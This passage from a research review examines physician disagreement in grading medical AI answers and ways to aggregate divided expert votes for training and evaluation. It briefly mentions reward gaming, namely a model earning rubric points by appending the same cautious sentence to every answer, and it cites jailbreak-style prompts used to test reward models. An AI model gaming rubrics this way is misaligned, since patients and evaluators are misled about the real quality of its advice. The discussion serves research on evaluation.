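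The depression result suggests that written criteria may not be enough to settle disputes. Psychiatry adopted explicit criteria largely to improve agreement, after research found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, as *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* recounts. The clinicians in the field trials had such criteria and a computerised checklist, but still agreed poorly on depression.

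In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha between individual readers was 0.51 for fractures and for enlarged hearts, 0.23 for fluid in the lungs and 0.18 for nodules. Even findings with an alpha of about 0.3 had raw agreement above 70%, because most of the X-rays did not show them.

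The radiologists disagreed about fractures mainly because some of them missed subtle ones. They disagreed about fluid in the lungs because they used different thresholds for calling a finding abnormal. Pointing out a missed fracture can settle the first kind of disagreement, but settling the second requires a rule for what counts as abnormal.

Disagreement between clinicians can change a patient's care. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, five readers assessed the same 60 cases of lung nodules, and pairs of readers recommended different follow-up in 39% of comparisons.

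### Physicians' grades in HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each of which was one answer to one conversation, judged on one of 34 criteria. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. A rough calculation from that 77% and the disagreement rate gives a kappa of just under 0.4, which is higher than for depression and lower than for post-traumatic stress disorder.

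The researchers then divided the variation in the judgements among its sources.

| Source | Share of variation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians pass more answers than others |
| Rubric criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

The physician share is small, so differences in how strictly physicians grade are not the main cause of disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Two physicians who each pass 77 of 100 answers can still disagree often if they fail different ones.

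The rubric share concerns whether answers pass, not whether physicians agree about them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed physician disagreement and found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the measure.

The 81.8% residual includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. If two physicians both see that one answer recommends calling an ambulance and another doesn't, their verdicts can differ between the two answers even though the physicians agree. Judging from the disagreement rate, splits over the same case make up a little under 60% of all the variation, and the rest of the residual, more than 20% of all the variation, comes from real differences between answers.

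Those splits have at least two causes. A physician may consistently judge a certain kind of case differently from colleagues, or may judge the same case differently on another day. No physician graded a case twice, so the data can't separate the two. The second could be large, judging by the pathologists who repeated only 53% of their atypia diagnoses. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read 65 lung scans twice, and one of them changed 21 of the readings.

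Most of the obvious explanations did not account for the disagreement. Among 26 medical specialties, no two differed significantly in how often their cases divided physicians. Accounting for HealthBench's labels for theme and type of behaviour left the unexplained disagreement almost unchanged. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria that call for a value judgement than about factual ones, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement.

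The most serious limitation is the small number of graders. In 94% of cases there were exactly two, so nearly every disagreement is between two physicians. A third physician might have shown that one of them held an unusual view, or that the profession is evenly divided. Agreement between two graders is also weak evidence. If 30% of all physicians would fail an answer, two chosen at random would agree about it 58% of the time.

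### Borderline answers and missing context

Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement was concentrated in borderline answers. They measured quality by the share of judgements that were passes. Where more than 94% were passes, physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a pass rate near one half leaves much more room for disagreement than a rate near 100%. The pattern remained when they left each case out of its own quality estimate, but it explained only about 3% of the variation. The fitted curve suggests that physicians also agree about clearly bad answers, but the evidence for this is weaker because the lowest quality band mixes bad answers with borderline ones.

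Disagreement also varied with the type of uncertainty. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately recorded whether the conversation was missing information or ambiguously phrased, and whether the medical question itself was unsettled. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or unclear information, 13.4% of cases in which only the medical question was unsettled, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

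The researchers express these differences as odds ratios. The odds of disagreement are the share of cases where clinicians disagreed divided by the share where they agreed. These odds are 28.0/72.0, or 0.39, when information is missing and 13.2/86.8, or 0.15, when nothing is uncertain, so missing information multiplies the odds by 2.55. For medical uncertainty alone, the ratio is 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so any effect is probably small.

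The chest-pain message suggests a possible reason for this. The man does not say whether the pain spreads to his arm. One physician may suspect a heart attack and fail answer B for asking questions before telling him to call an ambulance, while another suspects heartburn and passes it. By contrast, when the research on a treatment is unsettled, physicians can at least agree that a good answer should state this.

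Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that fuller scenarios could reduce disagreement. The benefit might be modest, because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation. The comparison was also observational, and the criteria for conversations with missing information may be harder to grade. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%. A better test would add the missing facts to the same conversations and have physicians grade answers again on the same criteria. Real patients leave things out, so developers would learn less about how a system behaves in use from a test made only of complete cases.

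### Model graders compared with physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement in HealthBench ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and the model grader, GPT-4.1. The grader's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. A grader can't score well on this measure just by passing everything.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on Chinese medical cases. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The table shows the macro F1 of each grader against each group.

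| Grader | Against group 1 | Against group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other physician group (average over the 11 models) | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained grader matched both groups more closely than they matched each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than a physician. If two physicians each follow the profession's usual view 85% of the time and depart from it independently, they will agree with each other about 75% of the time. A model that always gives the usual view will agree with each of them 85% of the time, even if the usual view is wrong and the model is therefore wrong every time.

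The design of some comparisons also favours the model. In *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, a jury of three models marked answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians marked answers from two of the datasets. Borgohain and Mariathas quote intraclass correlations of 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians. But the first figure is for agreement between the jury's average and the clinicians' average, while the second is for agreement between individual clinicians, whose marks are less steady than an average. That difference could easily account for the gap of 0.04.

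Borgohain and Mariathas contrast the 0.43 with their own physician figure of 2.4%, also an intraclass correlation. The two are not comparable, because the first is high when clinicians rank the answers alike and the second is high when some physicians are much stricter than others.

Other results on how closely models agree with experts are mixed. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found raw agreement of 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models agreed with the expert panels more closely than a second set of human panels did, though the second set re-scored only 30 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites contrary evidence, including a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

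Agreement depends heavily on how the criteria are written. *RubricsTree* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.431 between a panel of six experts and a grader that applied broad principles, and 0.787 for a grader that worked through small yes-or-no items.

An agreement score also doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.1 was too strict by the physicians' standards. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found model graders that were too lenient. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models answer what remained. A good answer would notice the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question.

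Four models graded the answers, and two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50. One clinician approved 52% of the sample and the other 70%, and they agreed on 74% of answers (kappa 0.47). The models approved between 66% and 84%. All four models approved 31 of the answers, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these and the more lenient one about a sixth. The models were most often unanimous on conversations where the deletion had removed something necessary, and their approval exceeded the clinicians' by the widest margin there.

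The sample is small, and many of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, which makes the messages look broken rather than incomplete. Even so, it shows how several graders can agree because they all miss the same problem. The DSM-5 researchers illustrate the general point with fever, since clinicians can reliably agree that a patient has a fever, but that doesn't identify the disease. Similarly, a model that matches physicians as well as they match each other has learned to grade as they do, but this doesn't show that following the advice would help the patient.

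### Predicting which cases will divide experts

If developers could tell in advance which cases will split physicians, they could send only those to more graders. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, tried this with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for eye damage caused by diabetes. They measured disagreement on an image as the probability that two randomly drawn grades differ:

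$$U = 1-\sum_{l} p_l^2$$

where $p_l$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $l$. If three doctors choose grade 1 and one chooses grade 2, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375.

One way to estimate $U$ is to train a model to predict the distribution of grades and then calculate $U$ from that prediction. Raghu and colleagues proved that this overstates disagreement when doctors have information that the model isn't given. For example, two patients might have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor might give the first a grade of 1 and the second a grade of 3. A model given only the photographs would predict an even split between the two grades for each patient, and therefore high disagreement, even though the doctors agreed about both. Training the model to predict $U$ directly avoids this error.

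The direct method reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 for the indirect one. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen high-disagreement case above a randomly chosen low-disagreement one, so random guessing gives 0.5. For a separate set of images, groups of specialists had discussed each case and agreed on a grade. The model ranked these images by how far it predicted individual doctors' grades would be from the agreed grade, and its ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades.

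Open-ended advice has proved much harder. Borgohain and Mariathas reached an AUC of only 0.58 using features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. When they converted the full text of each case into numbers that represent its meaning, the AUC was 0.485, no better than guessing.

The difference probably comes from the task. Graders answer the same question about every retinal photograph, on the same scale, and a blurred or borderline image looks difficult. In HealthBench, disagreement seems to depend on the combination of answer and criterion, and neither may look unusual alone. A shortage of grades doesn't fully explain the gap, because most of the retinal photographs had only one to three grades each. The HealthBench attempt also used a fairly simple method based on general-purpose text representations, whereas Raghu and colleagues trained an image network for the purpose,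 so a stronger method might do better.

Disagreement among model graders may help predict where clinicians will disagree. In Afrasyab's sample, ten answers were approved by two or three of the four models. The stricter clinician approved two of those ten and the more lenient one approved six, a much wider gap than on the answers all four models approved. Ten answers are far too few to rely on, but the idea would be easy to test on HealthBench's 29,511 cases, which already have physicians' verdicts.

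## Methods for training on divided expert opinion

Most training methods need a single label or score for each answer, so developers have to combine the judgments of physicians who disagree. How they do this can change the advice a model learns to give.

Suppose five physicians judge the same case. Three favour watchful waiting (delaying intervention while monitoring symptoms), and two favour urgent imaging. Suppose also that a missed emergency does 20 times as much harm as a needless scan.

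### Majority vote and expected harm

Majority vote treats waiting as the right answer, by three votes to two. It weights every physician equally, assumes that most of them are right, and doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do.

Another rule is to choose the advice with the lowest expected harm, which is the harm of a mistake multiplied by its probability. Suppose a needless scan does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 20, and the two votes out of five for imaging are treated as a 40% chance of an emergency. Waiting then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 20, or 8, and imaging has 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. Imaging is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%, so this rule would favor imaging with only one vote in five.

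This calculation treats vote shares as probabilities of an emergency, which is doubtful here because the physicians voted on what to do, not on whether the patient had an emergency. A missed emergency is so harmful that a physician who puts the risk at 10% should still vote for imaging. Treating that vote as certainty of an emergency and then multiplying by 20 counts the harm twice.

Suppose the three physicians who chose waiting put the risk of an emergency at 2% and the other two put it at 10%. The average is 5.2%, which gives waiting an expected harm of 1.04 and imaging 0.95, so the options are nearly equal. If the other two physicians had said 8%, the average would be 4.4% and waiting would be slightly better. It is therefore safer to ask physicians two separate questions, how likely an emergency is and how bad each mistake would be.

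Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, first trained a model to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a table of rewards and penalties that dermatologists had drawn up. The penalty for an error depended on the type of cancer. The share of melanomas the model detected rose from 61.4% to 79.5%, with no loss of average accuracy.

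When the only choice was to remove a lesion or dismiss it, lowering the probability at which the original model recommended removal worked about as well as reinforcement learning. When local treatment was also an option, the adjusted thresholds did better, mismanaging 5.2% of malignant lesions compared with 13.4% for the reward-trained model. Reinforcement learning did better for patients with many moles. It would have removed 34 of 55 early melanomas, compared with 14 for the standard thresholds, but it would also have put 42% of the harmless lesions under monitoring.

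### Adjudication

In adjudication, experts settle their disagreements by discussion, or another expert decides. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared adjudication with majority vote for grading diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded images alone, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

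Each specialist alone detected between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified by the agreed grades. Their majority vote detected 88%, and they identified the remaining 12% only through discussion. This comparison favours adjudication because it treats the agreed grades as the truth, but many of the changes look like real corrections. Of the differences between the agreed grades and the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, 36% came from missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20% from artefacts in the image.

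The choice of grades also affected which improvements the researchers could detect. Training on sharper images raised the model's AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 on the adjudicated grades, but by only about 1% on the majority grades. A team with only majority grades might have decided that sharper images weren't worth using. The researchers used the adjudicated grades for tuning and testing, while the 1.6 million training images had ordinary grades. The study is therefore good evidence for using adjudicated grades to choose between models, but it did not test them as the main training signal.

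Adjudication relies on discussion bringing experts closer to the truth, rather than to the view of the most senior or most confident person. Walter and Irwig warn that treating a senior clinician as error-free biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

Adjudication misses shared mistakes when experts discuss only the cases on which they disagree. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, if an image had not been adjudicated and the algorithm and the human grader agreed on its grade, that grade became the reference. If both had made the same mistake, it would be counted as correct for both.

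### Weighting physicians by reliability

Some physicians make more mistakes than others, and they make different kinds. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It counts how often each rater departs from that guess and in which direction, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The probability that a case belongs to category $k$ is then

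$$P(z=k\mid y_1,\dots,y_J)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

Here $z$ is the true category, $\pi_k$ is the share of all cases in category $k$, $y_j$ is rater $j$'s verdict, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives verdict $y_j$ when the true category is $k$.

In the five-physician example, suppose that 10% of such cases are emergencies. The three physicians who chose waiting usually ask for imaging in 60% of emergencies, and the two who chose imaging ask for it in 90%. All five ask for it in 10% of harmless cases. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.4³ × 0.9², or 0.0052, for an emergency and 0.9 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 0.0066, for a harmless case, so the chance of an emergency is 44%. If the two who chose imaging asked for it in half of all harmless cases, the vote would still be three to two, but the chance of an emergency would be only 3%, and waiting would do less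 expected harm.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) gives a real example in which five dentists checked X-rays for decay. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, and the fifth had the opposite pattern. Only the fifth dentist reported decay in 789 of the teeth. Majority vote labels all of these healthy, but the Dawid–Skene model can account for which dentist disagreed.

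Dawid–Skene assumes that each case has one true answer and that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters make the same mistake, the method treats it as the correct answer and rates anyone who disagrees as less reliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the method on language models acting as judges. On a dataset where the judges' errors were strongly correlated, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time and majority vote 72.0%. Physicians who trained on the same textbooks may also make correlated errors.

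When raters differ in quality, modelling their errors also helps in testing. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) found in *STABLEVAL* that modelling rater errors ranked AI systems more consistently than majority vote did.

Removing unreliable raters can also change the standard that the remaining ratings reflect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a study of general judgements of harm, found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than more consistent raters did. With small groups of raters, filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

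### Keeping only the cases on which experts agree

Developers can also drop the disputed cases and train on the rest. This assumes that the remaining cases resemble those the system will be used on, but experts often agree most readily on healthy patients.

*Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* describes 335 screening visits in Poland in which three specialists graded every eye. They agreed completely on 110 patients, 98% of whom had no retinopathy. They agreed on the severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. A training set limited to the agreed cases would therefore contain almost no serious disease.

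Discarding only the cases with the most disagreement does less damage. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* used the majority grade and discarded an eye only if all three ophthalmologists gave different grades. This still makes a test easier than real screening, where someone has to decide about those eyes too.

### Training on the spread of votes

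Instead of reducing five votes to one label, developers can train a model to predict how the votes divide. For the example, the loss is

$$-0.6\,\log p(\text{wait})-0.4\,\log p(\text{image})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each verdict. The loss is smallest when the model predicts 60% and 40%. A majority label would instead push it toward 100% for waiting, and nothing in the output would show that two physicians had wanted a scan.

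Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, used experts' votes to estimate when a medical model is likely to be wrong. They trained a set of $K$ models on the standard labels and then trained copies of them further on the votes. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty of a case is

$$U=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-\bar p)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tilde p_i(1-\tilde p_i)$$

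The predictions $p_i$ come from the models trained on standard labels, and $\bar p$ is their average, so the first term is large when those models disagree. The predictions $\tilde p_i$ come from the copies trained on votes, so the second term is large when experts would probably be divided. A predicted split of 60 to 40 contributes 0.24, and one of 98 to 2 contributes 0.02.

One task, with votes from six experts, was to decide from a photograph whether a blood sample had clumped. Training on the votes raised the AUC for picking out the model's errors from 0.900 to 0.942. Once the researchers set aside the most uncertain images for a human to check, fewer than 40% of the total, the model made no errors on the rest. On multiple-choice questions about medical research, with votes from only two experts, the AUC rose less, from 0.709 to 0.732. Using the experts' actual votes on the test questions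 gave an AUC of 0.818, so the model had learned only part of what divided them.

This method assumes that votes are divided because the case is difficult, but a careless rater can also divide them. Khalin and colleagues estimated uncertainty directly from experts' votes on blood samples and got better estimates from the three most accurate experts than from all six. Including the less accurate experts made clear cases look ambiguous.

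Outside medicine, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found that training on the spread of annotators' votes matched or improved accuracy on three image and language datasets and made the models' uncertainty follow the annotators' disagreement more closely. These results all concern tasks with a fixed set of answers. Free-text advice is harder because two physicians may want different things from the same paragraph.

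### Reward models that predict a range of ratings

An ordinary reward model can learn from all five votes, but training the decision-support model on its scores loses much of that information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60 to 40 split in favour of waiting over imaging gives waiting a score 0.41 higher. Training then favours waiting because of its higher score, just as majority vote would.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two answers, standard preference training ranks them by Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if raters differ in the same way about every answer. It can be wrong if a few raters see a grave danger in one answer, because comparisons don't record how much is at stake. They also proved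 that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores. In one version it gives each answer an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and when raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Training can then favour answers whose worst plausible score is still acceptable.

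The test used preferences from two sets of instructions, one asking raters to choose the more helpful answer and the other the less harmful, and prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. With the fixed-score version, this figure rose to 32.1% when answers were judged by their average predicted score, but fell to 13.4% when they were judged by the lowest 1% of their predicted range. Predicting the range therefore helped only when answers were judged by its low end.

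Comparisons alone don't determine how wide the spread should be. For example, doubling every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ leaves the loss above unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem by adding coarse labels of answer quality. A single average and spread also describe a split panel badly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated ratings of the same answer often form separate clusters, and it uses a model that can predict a distribution of ratings with more than one peak.

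A larger problem for medicine is that scoring each answer by its lowest rating lets the most alarmed physician veto it, so a policy trained this way might recommend a scan for every patient.

### Error, missing information and differences in values

The right method depends on why the physicians disagree. If one of them overlooked something on an image, discussion or reliability weighting can correct the error. If the case lacks a fact they all need, no way of combining their votes will supply it, and the best response may be to ask for it. If they agree on the facts but weigh the harms differently, or work in hospitals with different resources, neither side has made a mistake.

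In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied the difference between the first two causes in photographs of skin conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses for each case by likelihood, choosing from 419 conditions. Previous work had combined the rankings with a fixed formula and treated the top diagnosis as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead sampled many sets of diagnosis probabilities consistent with the rankings, with a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists.

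The top diagnosis changed between draws in at least a quarter of cases, and a model's measured accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points. In one case, the leading candidates were melanoma and a harmless growth of blood vessels. One model included melanoma in its three suggestions and another left it out, but a test that treated the harmless growth as the correct diagnosis would have scored them equally.

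Two dermatologists then discussed the most uncertain cases with the researchers. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it fits Borgohain and Mariathas's finding that physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed far more when information was missing. Adjudicating such cases would produce a confident label without new evidence.

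A dataset can record where experts disagree or lack enough information to judge. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of cancer treatment advice, includes "insufficient information" as one of its four labels. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 cases and gave their reasons, and the researchers kept the disagreements in the data.

Written reasons also help to identify differences in values or local rules. In the retinopathy study, some specialists had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as a reason for referral, while the protocol's limit was one. From the votes alone, these specialists would have seemed to have misread the images. Developers can also show the same physician the case again to check for carelessness, or add the missing fact and see whether the panel converges. If the disagreement remains after both tests, it is more likely to concern values.

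### Whose judgement counts

Every method above takes the panel as given, but who is on the panel can matter more than how their votes are combined. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, agreement on a chance-corrected scale was 0.57 among trainee dermatologists, 0.74 among qualified ones and 0.92 among nail specialists. This is a good reason to use specialists for questions about nails. The choice is less obvious for general advice, because specialists see a selected group of patients. The surgeons and family doctors who compared the *CLR-voyance* model with GPT-5 wanted different amounts of testing, so a panel of surgeons would have trained a different system from a panel of family doctors.

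The expert's country also matters. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* tested software on Aboriginal patients at a health service in Perth and compared it with a retina specialist certified in the United States. Such a specialist is a reasonable comparison for grading photographs on an international scale, but would be less so for deciding when to refer a patient, which depends on the distance to a clinic and the treatment available there.

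Patients rarely have a say in how outcomes are weighted, although they bear the consequences. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that their reward table included only physicians' preferences, and suggest that physicians and patients draw up such tables together. The 20 to 1 ratio in the five-physician example also depends on preferences, and physicians have no special expertise in how much a patient should mind an unnecessary night in hospital. A patient who has already had several false alarms may choose a lower ratio, and one who lives alone may choose a higher one.

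Adding patients to the pool of raters would not be enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-advice chatbot. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poorer students. Training on their pooled preferences makes the chatbot leave the grant out, even though a minority of users badly need to know about it. Advice for people with a rare disease could disappear in the same way.

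### Rewards for asking, stating uncertainty or referring

If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess always scores at least as well as admitting doubt. If a wrong answer instead loses 4 points, and referring the case to a human still earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than referring only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

A reward should include the harm that referral itself causes. Suppose that in the five-physician example, sending the case to a colleague adds 0.5 units of harm for the time it takes, plus 2 units for the delay if there is an emergency, and that the colleague then decides correctly. The table gives the expected harm of each choice.

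| Chance of an emergency | Wait | Order imaging | Refer to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 5.2% | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 8.00 | 0.60 | 1.30 |

Referral is best only for the middle row, where the choice is close. Always rewarding referral would delay care in the urgent case and waste the colleague's time on the safe one. The same reasoning applies to asking the patient a question, which usually takes less effort than referral but helps only if the answer could change the decision.

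Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, trained a model with a reward of this general type. The model directs the diagnosis and asks physicians to do what it can't, such as examinations and laboratory tests. The reward favors sequences of steps that lead to correct answers more often, and breaks ties in favor of those that ask for less help. Putting correctness first discourages the model from skipping a test it needs. But if it can guess a common diagnosis without the test that would confirm it, the guess earns the higher reward. The requests are for information, so the reward doesn't teach the model when to hand the decision to a physician.

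A model can earn a rubric point for stating uncertainty by adding the same cautious sentence to every answer. A better method is to have the model give a probability and subtract the squared error from its reward once the outcome is known. If the true chance of an emergency is 40%, an estimate of 40% loses 0.24 on average and an estimate of 0% loses 0.40, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual estimate. This method requires known outcomes. If training uses physicians' votes instead, the model learns to predict how physicians vote.

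Developers could also show a model the votes and let it decide whether to abstain. *ROUNDS* (2026) showed seven models how five clinicians had split between a correct and a wrong diagnosis. Six of the seven abstained most often when the vote was three to two for the wrong diagnosis, which is a sensible time to abstain. But their accuracy also rose with each extra vote for the correct diagnosis, even though the clinical findings stayed the same. A confident but mistaken panel would therefore make such a model more likely to choose the wrong diagnosis.

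### One standard or several

The best argument for a single standard is that a patient needs one clear piece of advice. A policy trained on two conflicting standards may advise one patient to go to hospital and another with the same symptoms to wait. A hospital can also check a system against one written standard much more easily than against a range of opinion. And the retinopathy work suggests that much disagreement between experts is error, which training should not preserve.

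*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a majority label hides disagreement and that a single annotator's label teaches the model one person's standard. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that training a language model can reduce several acceptable answers to one. The reward in the infertility study reduced several acceptable drug protocols to one.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem because they concern different stages. Developers can store every vote with its reason and still train the system to give one answer. Keeping the votes requires few resources and lets someone recombine them later with different harms or a different panel, which is impossible if only the majority label is kept. The single standard should cover facts and emergencies, such as when to call an ambulance. Where physicians agree that two treatments are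 reasonable, developers should reward either, and a good answer would explain the choice to the patient.

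## Tests of whether the advice clinicians prefer is correct and safe

All the methods for combining physicians' votes rely on the votes favouring better care. To check this, researchers need to know how often the answer a clinician prefers is also the more accurate and less harmful one. This requires a separate judgement of the same answers. Some researchers ask clinicians to score each answer for safety as well as choose between them. Others plant errors in the advice so they know in advance which answers are wrong.

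### Choices compared with the same clinicians' safety scores

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers from language models without knowing which model wrote each one. The data include 26,804 choices by more than 730 clinicians in at least 28 countries. They cover 13 models and 9,236 prompts, ranging from short questions to full case descriptions.

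The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (being factually correct and in line with current guidelines). A score of −1 or −2 counts as a clinically meaningful failure. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who made the choice had also scored both answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tied | Chosen answer scored lower | Scored higher, leaving out ties |
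|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, the chosen answer had no advantage over the rejected one. In 19.8% of votes, it had no advantage on any criterion. In nearly all of these votes, clinicians had given both answers the same score. When they saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time.

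When two answers tie, both may send the man with chest pain to hospital, in which case it is reasonable to choose the clearer one. One may be safer than the other, but by less than a full step on a five-point scale. Or both may tell him to wait until morning, in which case the vote produces a preference pair whose preferred answer is dangerous. The paper does not report how many ties were of this last kind. These ties matter most for training because a preference pair does not record that both answers were bad.

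Pairs in which both answers fail are probably common in some fields. Of 1,226 answers about heart tracings (ECGs), 89.9% failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If two answers about the same tracing failed independently, both would fail in about 81% of pairs. In reproductive health, only 3.6% of answers failed.

These figures compare clinicians' choices with their own scores. A clinician who likes an answer overall may score it generously on every criterion, which would make contradictions look rarer than they are. An error the clinician missed affects neither the choice nor the score.

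### What predicts the choice

Elhassan and colleagues also examined which differences between two answers predict the clinician's choice. They measured this with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a statistical model that uses the differences, and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood of one that doesn't. The result is 0 if the differences don't help predict the choices and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. It was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness scores, 0.588 for what the researchers call surface features (length, clarity and completeness), and 0.731 for everything together.

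The researchers conclude that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference between 0.551 and 0.588 is small. The two values add up to 1.14, far above the 0.731 for all features, so much of what the two groups predict must be the same. Completeness is also an odd thing to call a surface feature in medicine, since a reply to the man with chest pain that doesn't mention an ambulance is both incomplete and dangerous. The better-supported finding is that clinicians respond to something besides safety, because adding surface features to the safety scores improves prediction by about 0.18.

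Clinicians' choices look least reliable for long cases and long answers. Accuracy failures rose from 23.7% on shorter case descriptions to 38.7% on longer ones, and harmlessness failures rose from 22.0% to 36.9%. The models were hardly more cautious on long cases, referring the patient onward in 1.4% of them compared with 1.1% of short ones. Longer answers failed on accuracy 49.6% of the time, compared with 24.1% for shorter ones, yet the answers clinicians chose were generally longer than those they rejected. Clinicians' preference for a model correlated with its accuracy at 0.62 among short answers but only 0.01 among long ones.

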